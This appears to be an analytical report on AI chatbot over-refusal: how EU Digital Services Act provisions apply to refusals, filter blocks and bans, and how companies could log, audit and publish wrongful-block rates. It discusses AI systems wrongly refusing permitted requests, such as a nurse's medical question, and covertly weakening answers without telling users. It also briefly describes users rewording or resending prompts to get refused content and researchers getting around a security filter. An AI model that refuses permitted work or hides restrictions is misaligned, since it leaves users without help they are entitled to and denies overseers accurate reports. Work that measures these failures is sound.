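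Such programmes may help a vaccine researcher more than an appeal would, because they remove many blocks at once. But approving an application doesn't reverse the earlier blocks. If the public version's rules forbid work on dangerous viruses, those blocks were correct, and approval gives the researcher different rules from then on. A rejection doesn't confirm that the blocks were right either, since the company may have been unable to verify the applicant's identity. A nurse with a single question about a breast check is unlikely to apply at all.

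## Does EU law require AI refusals to be reported?

The DSA requires AI companies to report some of what they block, mainly accounts they ban and user-shared material they remove. It probably doesn't require them to send users a formal notice when a chatbot refuses a question, or to file the refusal in the public database. It is less clear whether they must count refusals and publish their filters' error rates. That question became more important when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, but the designation didn't settle it.

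Suppose the nurse from the earlier example uploads the breast-check drawing to a chatbot and asks whether the steps are right. The model might refuse to answer, or a filter might block the request. If the nurse gets an answer and shares the conversation through a link, the company might disable the link. It might also ban the nurse's account. If the company's rules permit medical images, all four actions are wrongful blocks, but the DSA treats them differently.

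### Is a refusal content moderation?

Article 3(t) of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), defines content moderation as what providers of intermediary services do to detect, identify and address information "provided by recipients of the service" that is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. Moderation includes making this information less available or visible, and stopping users from providing it, for example by suspending their accounts.

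The disabled link clearly fits this definition, and so does the ban if the drawing prompted it. A filter block also fits fairly well, since the nurse provided the drawing and the classifier detected it. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) reads the definition very broadly, so that any activity addressing what users post or how they behave can count. Husovec is writing about platforms, but the same reading would also cover a filter that checks prompts. That reading is less convincing for a filter that stops an answer, because the model wrote the answer.

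A model refusal is harder to classify. It could count as moderation because the model is responding to a prompt it treats as breaking the rules. But the prompt stays in the nurse's conversation, and the model never produced an answer that could be removed.

A more basic objection is that a chatbot may not be an intermediary service at all. The DSA covers services that transmit, cache or store information for their users, and writing new text is none of these. Article 2(2) excludes other services even when people reach them through an intermediary service. On this view, the DSA applies to the company's hosting of the nurse's shared conversation, but not to the chatbot's answers or refusals. One could reply that a chatbot stores prompts and uploaded files at the user's request, so it is a hosting service that also processes what it stores.

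### Which blocks need a statement of reasons?

Even if a refusal is content moderation, the company doesn't necessarily have to explain it to the user. According to Husovec, the broad definition mostly determines what companies must include in their public reports. The right to an explanation comes from Article 17, which applies only to hosting services and has a closed list of restrictions:

- limits on the visibility of specific items, including removal
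- limits on payments
- suspension or termination of the service "in whole or in part"
- suspension or termination of the account

The disabled link and the ban are both on Article 17's list, but the article applies only when the company acts because of information the user provided. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported locations, and it is doubtful whether those bans need a statement of reasons.

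The best argument that a refusal or a filter block must be reported rests on the words "in part". Husovec counts suspending a user's rights on a service, or even reducing its speed, as a service restriction. Switching a user to a weaker model, as some of Anthropic's filters do, is similar to slowing the service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* classes warnings to users as suspensions of the service, and by that classification a blocked answer would seem to be a suspension too.

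But OpenAI was choosing a category in a reporting template, not interpreting Article 17. "Suspension" also suggests something that lasts, whereas the nurse can send another message straight away.

Users have a somewhat stronger claim to an explanation when a filter blocks something than when a model refuses. Husovec distinguishes general changes to a system from restrictions on specific items. A platform that starts to downrank all violent content must disclose the change publicly, while one that imports a blacklist of particular items must give each affected user an explanation. By analogy, training a model to be cautious about biology is a general change, but a classifier that flags the nurse's drawing acts on a specific item.

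Husovec warns that reading the visibility rule too broadly could seriously strain product development, and that reading it too narrowly would defeat its purpose. Husovec also agrees, to a limited extent, that procedural rights should depend on a restriction's severity. A refused question is usually less serious for the user than a lost account, so this approach would support a lighter procedure for refusals.

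Notices needn't be expensive, because Article 17 allows them to be automated. A chatbot could immediately tell the user which rule it applied, whether a filter made the decision and how to contest it. Most refusals today leave out at least some of this information.

Notices would matter most for restrictions that users can't see, such as the weakened answers that Fable 5 gave to some requests at launch. These resemble shadow banning, in which a platform hides someone's posts from others without telling them. Husovec lists shadow banning as a visibility restriction. If Article 17 covered weakened answers, Anthropic would have had to inform each affected user in the EU by the time the restriction took effect.

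### Complaints and the public database

The right to an internal complaint (Article 20) and the duty to file statements in the public database (Article 24(5)) apply only to online platforms. Online platforms are hosting services that, at a user's request, spread information to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. The European Commission confirms that the database accepts statements only from platforms.

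The nurse's conversation is private, so even if a court decided that a refusal needs a statement of reasons, the company wouldn't have to file that statement in the database or accept a complaint about the refusal under Article 20. The nurse couldn't take the case to a dispute body either.

OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and publish them in a store. The store appears to be an online platform, so if OpenAI removes a GPT from it, the creator should be able to complain and have the complaint decided under the supervision of qualified staff.

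A shared chat is a less certain case. Anyone might open a link that the nurse posts publicly, but a service isn't a platform under the DSA if public sharing is only a "minor and purely ancillary feature" of it. Bans are also uncertain. One account may give access to both private chats and a public store, and the DSA doesn't make clear whether a user can complain under Article 20 about a ban for something typed in a private chat.

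When a company blocks a web page from a chatbot's search results, any right to an explanation would probably belong to the website. Husovec argues that if search engines count as hosting services, they would have to give a statement of reasons to sites they delist under privacy law. People who wanted to see the page could in theory count as "affected" too, but Husovec doubts that lawmakers had them in mind. Article 17 therefore probably wouldn't entitle users to an explanation when an overcautious filter hides a harmless page from them.

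### Public reports on accuracy

Article 15 applies more widely. It covers all intermediary services, even those that don't host content or make it public, except those run by small companies. Providers must report the number and type of measures they take on their own initiative. Under Article 15(1)(e) and the EU template, they must also report accuracy, precision and recall for any automated moderation.

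If a filter block on an intermediary service is content moderation, the company must count such blocks and publish figures on the filter's mistakes, even if it doesn't owe the blocked users an explanation. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a measure of over-refusal. The reporting duty is much harder to apply to model refusals, because the company would have to treat the model that answers questions as a moderation tool too.

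The figures might still reveal little about real use, because a company could measure its filter on prompts it had written itself.

Article 15 also requires companies to report how many complaints they receive through any system their terms provide, and how many decisions they reverse as a result. If refusals are content moderation, a company would have to report these figures for refusals only if it lets users appeal them. This gives companies a small incentive not to offer appeals.

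The table shows the most plausible reading of each provision. Regulators and courts could decide the doubtful cases differently.

| Duty | Model refusal | Filter block | Disabled chat link or removed GPT | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as content moderation, Article 3(t) | Doubtful | Probably, if it acts on the prompt | Yes | Yes, if based on what the user provided |
| Statement of reasons, Article 17 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
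| Internal complaint, Article 20 | Not for private chats | Not for private chats | Yes for GPTs in the store, unclear for links | Unclear if based on private chats |
| Public database, Article 24(5) | Not for private chats | Not for private chats | Yes for GPTs in the store, unclear for links | Unclear if based on private chats |
| Accuracy figures, Article 15(1)(e) | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if automated | Yes, if automated |

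### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because one of the ways it can respond to prompts is by searching the web.

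The designation rested on ChatGPT's search function having 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million threshold. That number has since grown to an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer, 2026) reported 120.4 million for the same period a year earlier.

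Before the decision, lawyers debated whether a service that writes its own answers can be a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it can, because the law should look at what a service does for its users. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* also compared ChatGPT to a search engine, because it can direct people to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. Two chatbots that refuse the same question could therefore have different duties, depending on whether they are built into a social network.

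Only some of ChatGPT's users use search, and many conversations don't involve it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the service's functions. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messaging. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function in its own right.

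Refusals are especially hard to assign to either the search function or the chat function. ChatGPT can decide for itself whether to search the web. If it refuses the nurse's question before deciding, there is no way to tell whether the request was a search. Counting only requests that led to a search would leave out most refusals of this kind, while counting every request that might have led to one would include much of the chat function.

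The designation also doesn't turn ChatGPT into a hosting service or an online platform, so by itself it doesn't give users a right to a statement of reasons or an internal complaint. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, undergo yearly independent audits, and give regulators and researchers access to data.

The risk assessment must cover the service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function. OpenAI might then have to consider whether widespread wrongful refusals restrict people's access to information. But it could do so without publishing an over-refusal rate, because a requirement to assess risks is much looser than a requirement to report accuracy figures.

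Claude had too few EU users to fall under these duties at the last count on Anthropic's help page, which put the number "well below" 45 million for the six months to 31 October 2025. That count is now more than a year old.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two kinds of data access under Article 40 of the DSA. Article 40(12) lets researchers, without official vetting, use data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This would help little in studying refusals, which mostly happen in private conversations. The conversations that people choose to share are unlikely to be typical.

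Article 40(4) is more promising. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data if their work helps detect or understand systemic risks in the EU or judge how well the company reduces them. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

A study of over-refusal would need a similar link to a systemic risk. A study of wrongly refused health questions might qualify, since public health is one of the risks that Vermeulen and Lemoine list, but a study of whether one filter is slightly too strict might not. Researchers' access to platform data under Article 40 has been unreliable so far, so even with a right to request ChatGPT's data starting in January, they may not get it soon.

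### How OpenAI and Anthropic reported on 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish annual DSA reports using the same template, but they apply it differently. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers within the DSA's scope. Anthropic says the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

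OpenAI's longer list doesn't mean that it counts refusals. In its report for 2024, OpenAI explained that the entry for ChatGPT covered terminated accounts and the moderation of specific features. The measures it said it might take included closing accounts, disabling shared links, blocking search results and removing GPTs from the store, but not refusals by the model. The letter for 2025 doesn't mention refusals either.

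Anthropic is more explicit about the boundary. It describes training Claude to handle harmful requests as "safety-by-design", which also protects users in parts of the service outside the DSA. Its report covers content moderation on the features the DSA covers. Under that division, a refusal that Claude learned in training is a property of the product and doesn't appear in the report as a moderation decision.

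Anthropic's overview doesn't explain whether a request blocked by a filter in an ordinary chat counts as a moderation measure. Readers would need to know this to use the totals as evidence of over-refusal. The company says that classifiers look for violations of its usage policy in real time, and that it reports on its "proactive detection systems" for in-scope services. It also reports web addresses that its search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction.

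Another problem is that OpenAI's way of counting can understate the minimum share of suspensions that were wrong. Suppose a company warns 90,000 users, suspends 10,000, and later reverses 1,000 of the suspensions. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 10% of the suspensions were wrong. If the company also reports the warnings as suspensions, the total rises to 100,000 and the minimum appears to be 1%. OpenAI also counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content, so removing a post and closing the account that posted it adds two to the total.

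Neither company's covering document gives a number of complaints, a number of reversals or an error rate. Those figures belong in the spreadsheets that the companies publish with these documents. In OpenAI's spreadsheet, a zero means nothing happened and a blank means the field doesn't apply. A blank for complaints would therefore show that OpenAI thinks it has no duty to report them, while a zero would show that nobody complained.

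OpenAI's report for 2024, which predates the common template, shows how little a company can disclose under the heading of accuracy. OpenAI gave no error rate for its automated moderation of GPTs and instead cited a 42% improvement in the "area under precision recall curve" on an internal test. This measure combines a filter's precision at every level of recall into one score between 0 and 1. A 42% relative improvement could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.6 to 0.85, and a filter scoring 0.28 would still be poor. Even with the actual scores, readers could not tell how many acceptable GPTs the filter blocked at the setting OpenAI used.

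Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals but doesn't break them down by region, so they don't provide the missing EU figures. Even complete EU ban figures would leave out nearly everyone who got a refusal and kept their account.

### The AI Act and the 2027 review

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds little on reporting refusals. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and those with the most capable models to also test them and reduce systemic risks. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots raise risks as EU urged to enforce DSA rules* describes the Act as focused on risks from models rather than from the services people use. A company could include over-refusal in its tests, but these duties don't require it to notify a user of a refusal, hear an appeal or publish how many of its refusals were wrong.

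The EU could close the gap by changing the DSA. CCDH (2026), which campaigns against online hate, wants the 2027 review of the law to add "online chatbots" as a separate category, alongside platforms and search engines. That would remove much of the doubt about whether the law covers refusals, although lawmakers would still have to decide which refusals need a notice or an appeal.

Most of the pressure for such a change comes from people who think chatbots refuse too little. CCDH bases its case on chatbots that help users plan violence, and Digital Watch reports a test in which eight of ten systems produced harmful information or encouraged violence. If new rules penalised only missed violations, companies would have a reason to block more, and wrongful blocks would probably increase. Requiring companies to report precision or a false positive rate for chat filters as well would at least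 make those wrongful blocks visible.

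## What would a company have to record to report a real over-refusal rate?

An AI company would have to log every refusal and have reviewers judge a random sample of them, including refusals that nobody contested. Companies already log many of the details for billing and developers. Deciding what counts as one refusal and checking private conversations without exposing them are harder.

### What counts as one refusal

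A removed post stays down unless the platform restores it. But when a chatbot refuses a question, the user can reword it and try again within seconds, so the number of refusals depends partly on how persistent people are.

Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples uploads the breast-check drawing and gets two refusals before a third wording works. The failure rate is 67% by request, because two of the three requests failed, 100% by conversation, because the only conversation contained a refusal, and 0% by task, because the nurse eventually got the answer.

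Persistent rule-breakers can make a service look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 people each get one wrongful refusal, and another 100 each try a forbidden request 20 times and are refused every time. Then 100 of the 2,100 refusals, or 4.8%, were wrong, but the share rises to half if each person's attempts are counted as one task. In one of the logs Kireyev analysed, 41% of the messages users sent after a refusal were empty. These made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused.

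The best main unit to record is probably the request, meaning one message from a user or one call from a developer's software, along with everything the service does in response. Requests are easy to count, and a reviewer can judge them one at a time. Each record should also link to earlier attempts at the same thing, so that the company can report how many people never got an answer. A language model could do most of the linking within a conversation, but it would miss attempts made in a new one.

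Software can also retry refused requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that lets developers pass a refused request to as many as three other models in turn. These attempts are all part of one request, which should count as blocked if the model the user asked for didn't answer.

A company would have to record partial answers separately, because test designers disagree about whether they are refusals, and the choice can change a score by 30 points or more. The company could then publish one rate that counts them as refusals and one that doesn't. A filter can also cut off an answer midway. Anthropic tells developers to discard whatever arrived before the cut, so a cut-off answer should count as no answer unless another model finishes it.

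Switches to a weaker model are easy to undercount. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, Anthropic's developer service sends later requests that allow fallbacks straight to that model for about an hour. A count of blocks would omit these requests because no filter blocks them. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. One wrongful block at the start of a 30-message conversation could also affect the next 29 answers. The log should mark these later answers as downgraded but count them separately, since some of the requests would have triggered the filter anyway.

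The log also has to include restrictions that users can't see, such as the weakened answers Fable 5 gave at launch. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes OpenAI's plan to notify users whose coding requests its security checks had rerouted, which suggests that some of them hadn't known about the rerouting. If a company leaves out hidden restrictions, its published rate will omit the mistakes that users are least able to report.

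Some interventions only slow the user down. OpenAI says on a help page for GPT-5.6 that many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity can trigger extra checks on everything the account sends for a while, whatever the subject. A company should record these delays but not count them as refusals.

A rate per request can be misleading for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If a task needs 200 requests and a filter stops the agent at the 180th, fewer than 1% of its requests were refused, but the user has an unfinished task. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal on the company's service for running agents ends the agent's turn and leaves the session idle. A company should also report the share of agent tasks that a refusal stopped, and how many of those the agent later finished.

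### What to log for each refusal

If a filter mistook the nurse's drawing for pornography, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the nurse's question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | One, a minute before | Separating retries from new requests |
| Date and versions | 3 March, with the versions of the model, filter and rules in use | Tracing a change in the error rate |
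| Product and access level | Consumer app, ordinary account | Comparing products and types of user |
| Language | Finnish | Finding languages with more mistakes |
| Layer that acted | Filter on the request | Knowing what to fix |
| Trigger | Uploaded image | Explaining blocks on harmless messages |
| Rule applied | Sexual content | Judging whether the block was right |
| Source of the rule | The AI company | Separating its rules from those of its business customers |
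| Result | A weaker model answered, and the user saw a notice | Separating downgrades from complete refusals |
| Appeal | None | Estimating who appeals |
| Later review | Wrongful, because the rules permit medical images | Calculating the error rate |

The date and versions matter because a company can retune a filter at any time, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, so a rate without a date soon becomes hard to interpret. The access level matters because Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it refines its filters, so the same question could pass on one account and fail on another.

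Anthropic already gives developers some of these fields. When a filter declines a request, the response can name one of five categories, such as biology or cybersecurity, and give a short explanation. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response also lists every model that attempted the request. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that filter blocks and model refusals return the same "refusal" code. When the category is blank, a developer can't reliably tell whether the filter or the model refused, so that needs a separate field.

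Anthropic also seems to have estimates of its mistakes already. It charges for some refusals in three categories, including biology, because it measures "low volumes of false positives" there. The help page on Opus 5 describes the same categories as having the lowest false positive rates, but neither page gives the numbers. A low volume doesn't imply a low rate, since a filter that rarely blocks anything will make few mistakes even if most of its blocks are wrong.

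The rule is the hardest field to fill in for model refusals. A filter belongs to a category, but a model that declines in its own words may not be applying any particular rule, and its explanation may be false. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked 10 models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

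A company therefore shouldn't log the model's stated reason as the rule. A separate model could suggest which published rule best fits each refusal, and a reviewer could check the suggestions for refusals in the audit sample. If no rule fits, the refusal was wrongful by definition, unless the model couldn't do the task.

### When another business sets some of the rules

Social media platforms mostly enforce their own rules, but many people use an AI model through another company's product, and that company adds its own rules. If a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, the chatbot should decline the nurse's question about the drawing, even though the AI company's rules allow it. It would be unfair to count that refusal as the AI company's over-refusal. But excluding every refusal in a business customer's product could undercount over-refusals, because the model may also refuse questions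 that the bank wants it to answer.

The AI company would have to record whether each refusal was based on its own rules or on the instructions a business gave the model. Reviewers would need to see those instructions along with the request, and would judge the refusal against both sets of rules. The AI company could then publish one over-refusal rate for its own rules and tell each business how often the model refused something the business had permitted.

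The log should also record how many people each ban affects, because one wrongful ban could affect one person or thousands. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a business can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users. If one user's requests look suspicious, OpenAI can cut off that user after a human review and warnings. Without the identifiers, it may temporarily cut off the entire business.

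Some business customers also have agreements under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data. OpenAI can still count refusals for these customers, but reviewers can't read the requests later. A company in this position should publish the share of its traffic that the audit couldn't cover, rather than assume the same error rate there.

### Telling the user why

A useful notice would show the nurse that a filter had blocked the request, that the uploaded image had triggered it and that the rule concerned sexual content, and it would include an appeal button. The Oversight Board has proposed part of this. It wants AI companies to tell users clearly and specifically when the law, company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer, including which restriction applied and in which country.

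*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that people generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and offer alternatives. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate an AI system's responses over 18 interactions. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so people might react differently to refusals on safety grounds.

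The participants also preferred made-up answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate than true ones. A company can't use dissatisfaction or a count of thumbs-down clicks to measure how many refusals were wrong, because people may dislike a correct refusal as much as a mistaken one.

The main objection to notices is that they could help attackers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic made this argument for the hidden restriction on Fable 5. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic still concluded that hiding the restriction had been the wrong choice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude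 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

Visible safeguards may well cause more wrongful blocks, at least for a while. But nobody outside Anthropic could check its statement that the hidden safeguard made very few mistakes, and the people affected had no reason to complain. Even without a notice, most attackers learn something, because they can see that they didn't get an answer.

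A notice that quotes the exact phrase that triggered a filter could reveal a lot about how the filter works, while one that says only "biology" reveals little. A company could therefore give specific reasons for low-risk rules, such as those on nudity, and broad ones for rules on weapons. Broad reasons make appeals harder, since a researcher who learns only that a request involved "biology" may not know what to explain. The company could partly make up for this by publishing more detailed statistics after it has replaced the filter they describe.

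### A one-step appeal

A post restored on appeal can still reach people, but when a chatbot refuses a request, there is no existing content to restore. A nurse who appeals a refusal will probably have reworded the question or asked another chatbot by the time a reviewer agrees that it should have been answered. Few people will appeal a refusal when they can get around it much more quickly.

OpenAI currently asks people whose harmless requests it repeatedly blocks to contact its support team with the exact message they saw, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request ID if they have it, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. The company's systems should already have nearly all of this. The user could instead click once to send the logged request for review and give reviewers permission to read that exchange. They could also add a sentence of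 explanation.

An appeal, unlike feedback, has to end in a decision that the user receives and the company logs. If the reviewer finds that the rules allowed the request, the service should answer it with the original model and stop the filter from blocking the same conversation again. Rerunning the request isn't enough, because the filter would probably block it again, and a model might refuse or answer by chance.

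Some people would use appeals to test the filters or waste reviewers' time. A company could limit the number of appeals per account, but it would have to report how many appeals the limit blocked, because strict limits can also change the reversal rate.

### Auditing refusals that nobody contested

The company would have to draw refusals at random from its log, whether or not anyone had complained, and have reviewers judge each one against the rules in force on the day of the refusal. Appeals wouldn't give an error rate, even if they were easy to file, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample.

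The company has to find the refusals before it can draw a sample. Filter blocks leave a code in the log, but a model refusal may look like any other reply, so another model has to identify it. Kireyev did this for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, judging only the first reply in each. At that price, labelling 100 million replies would cost about $30,000. When two judge models both labelled a reply, they agreed 89% of the time, so reviewers would also have to confirm that each sampled item was a refusal.

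The reviewers should see everything the model read, including files, earlier messages and any instructions from a business. Otherwise they could misjudge a case like the blocked "hello" on Fable 5. They also need a way to mark a case as unclear. The company could then publish the rate twice, once counting the unclear cases as right and once counting them as wrong.

The same prompt can get different answers, as the *Encanto* request did, so reviewers should judge whether the rules allowed the request, regardless of how the model responded. They could also run a wrongly refused prompt ten more times on the same version of the model. If the model answers nine times, the user could probably have got an answer by trying again. The mistake is much more serious for anyone who needs that information if the model never answers.

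Reading private chats to check whether a refusal was fair could do more harm than the refusal did, because they may contain a diagnosis, a legal problem or a company's unpublished code. Most posts that platforms remove, by contrast, were meant for other people to see.

An audit of refusals can be small. Reviewing 4,000 refusals from a service with 100 million requests would mean reading one request in 25,000. The company could remove names and account details first, and hire reviewers with no other access to its data.

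Asking users for permission would protect privacy better, but the sample would no longer be random. People with embarrassing questions might decline more often, and these may be the questions that a filter most often gets wrong. The company could instead have a language model judge the full random sample on the company's own servers, while people check its judgements only on conversations whose users agreed. But the model may make the same mistakes as the filter, and the conversations users agree to share may not reveal this.

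The published data doesn't need to include any text. Kireyev released labels and scores for each conversation, along with a hash, which is a code computed from the text. Researchers can use the hashes to match records without reading them. Hashes aren't perfectly private, because someone who guesses a short prompt can compute its hash and look for a match.

Outside auditors would make the results more credible, since a company that draws its own sample could leave out inconvenient cases. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose checking platforms' published totals against individual records and internal data. The same check would work for AI refusals. They note that researchers can work with the most sensitive data in secure environments, without taking copies.

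An auditor could also test whether the log is complete by sending the service 1,000 requests from ordinary accounts, noting which ones it refused, and looking for those refusals in the log. If 5% of them were missing, the company's refusal counts would be about 5% too low. This test matters because some platforms' public records under the DSA omit most of what they restricted.

### A worked example

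The following numbers are invented. In six months, an AI service receives 100 million requests. Its filters block 200,000 of them, and its model refuses another 800,000. Reviewers examine a random sample of 2,000 refusals from each layer and find that 30% of the filter blocks and 15% of the model refusals were wrong.

The company multiplies each share by the number of refusals in that layer and adds the results, as Meta does for its wrongful removals:

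**200,000 × 30% + 800,000 × 15% = 60,000 + 120,000 = 180,000 wrongful blocks**

That is 18% of all refusals and 0.18% of all requests.

Over the same period, users file 2,000 appeals, and the company reverses 900 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 45%, but the reversals expose only 0.09% of the refusals as wrong. Each figure answers a different question:

| Question | Answer | 95% margin of error |
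|---|---|---|
| How likely is a request to end in a wrongful block? | 0.18% | 0.17% to 0.19% |
| When the service refuses, how often is it wrong? | 18% | 16.7% to 19.3% |
| How often are the filters wrong when they block? | 30% | 28% to 32% |
| How often is the model wrong when it refuses? | 15% | 13.4% to 16.6% |
| How often do people who appeal win? | 45% | None, as it covers every appeal |
| What share of refusals do appeals alone show to be wrong? | At least 0.09% | None, as it covers every appeal |

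The 45% is the most exact of the error figures and the least useful to someone choosing a chatbot. It is high because users who were wrongly refused were more likely to appeal. If the company decided every appeal correctly, 0.5% of the wrongly refused requests led to an appeal, compared with 0.13% of the rightly refused ones. Reading the 0.09% as the error rate would be just as misleading, since the audit's estimate of the true rate is about 200 times as high.

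Which layer to fix first depends on the goal. A block by the filters is twice as likely to be wrong as one by the model, but the model causes twice as many wrongful blocks overall. Halving the model's mistakes would prevent 60,000 wrongful blocks, as many as eliminating the filters' mistakes would.

The company could estimate the total slightly more precisely with the same 4,000 reviews by examining 1,000 filter blocks and 3,000 model refusals. The margin of error on the total would shrink from about 13,000 wrongful blocks to 12,000, though the margin on the filters' error rate would grow from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. At ten minutes per case, 4,000 reviews would take about 670 hours, or four months' work for one person. Separate results for each language would require more reviews, because a language with 1% of the refusals would contribute only about 40 cases.

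These margins cover only random sampling error. If the reviewers accepted one in ten wrongful refusals as correct, and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 20% rather than 18%. The total would also be too low if the judge model missed some refusals.

These averages also don't show how unevenly the mistakes are spread across people. Willison quotes Anthropic giving both a share of traffic and a share of organisations for Fable 5's hidden restriction. A company should likewise report how many people had at least one wrongful block and how many had ten or more.

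### If the company changes the definition

A company that has to publish an over-refusal rate could lower it by changing what counts as a refusal. If every filter block in the example led to an answer from a weaker model, the company could stop counting these switches as refusals. Its count of wrongful blocks would then fall from 180,000 to 120,000, and the rate from 0.18% to 0.12%, with no change for users.

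A company could also lower its rate by changing its rules. Anthropic counts blocks in its safety margin as false positives. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Another company could write the margin into its rules and count the same blocks as correct. If 50,000 of the 60,000 wrongful filter blocks in the example were in such a margin, counting them as correct would lower the rate to 0.13%.

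The total number of refusals is harder to disguise. In both cases the service still turns away or downgrades a million requests, or 1% of the total. If the company published that number beside the error rate, readers could see that the filters hadn't changed. When a company changes its rules or its method, reviewers could also judge the same sample under the old and new versions.

The EU's template for platform reports is a useful precedent. The European Commission lets platforms publish corrected reports when they find errors or change their methods, but they must mark and date each version and keep all versions public for at least five years. The template also fixes the reporting periods and requires a machine-readable format.

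Fixed totals would also prevent a company from publishing only its improvements. Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology fallbacks for Fable 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both are large improvements, but an 85% cut could take a block rate from 10% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%. A biology student would still be blocked regularly in the first case but almost never in the second.

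### Reporting missed harm as well

If companies compete only on their over-refusal rate, the easiest way to lower that rate is to let more dangerous requests through. A company that publishes its rate therefore also needs to publish an estimate of how many dangerous requests it failed to block.

Companies sometimes report how often a filter blocks harmful requests but not how often it flags harmless ones. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 after researchers found a way around the old one. Anthropic reported that the new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. It gave no figure for the harmless requests, so readers couldn't judge whether the better blocking was worth the extra false flags.

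Wei and colleagues warn that a single summary score can hide whether a platform blocks too much or too little, and that companies can choose the measure that makes them look best when reporting rules are vague. An AI company could avoid both problems by publishing estimated counts of correct blocks, wrongful blocks, missed violations and correctly allowed requests, since readers can calculate all the usual rates from them.

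To estimate missed violations, reviewers have to look at requests that the service answered, of which there are 99 million in the example. Suppose they examine a random 20,000 and find 10 that the service should have refused. That suggests about 50,000 missed violations, but with only 10 cases, the true number could plausibly be from 24,000 to 91,000. The service correctly refused 820,000 requests, so its recall is about 94%, with a range of 90% to 97%.

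The same sample can reveal refusals that the judge model mislabeled as answers. But it makes the privacy problem worse, because it involves reading five times as many conversations as the audit of refusals, and nearly all of them belong to people who never triggered a safeguard. Stratified sampling would reduce the number that people have to read.

Publishing how much harm a service misses could also show attackers where it is weakest. This risk is greater than the risk from notices, because attackers who saw a low recall for biology would know that the filter is worth attacking. A company could give outside auditors the current figures and publish them by category only after strengthening the filter, or it could publish a range instead of an exact number.

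Combining the two figures into one score requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Missing one request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than every wrongful block in the example, while missing a request for a rude poem matters less than refusing to explain how to check a breast for lumps. A company should therefore report the figures separately for each category of rule, because a high rate of wrongful blocks may be reasonable for a filter on weapons but is much harder to justify for a filter on nudity.
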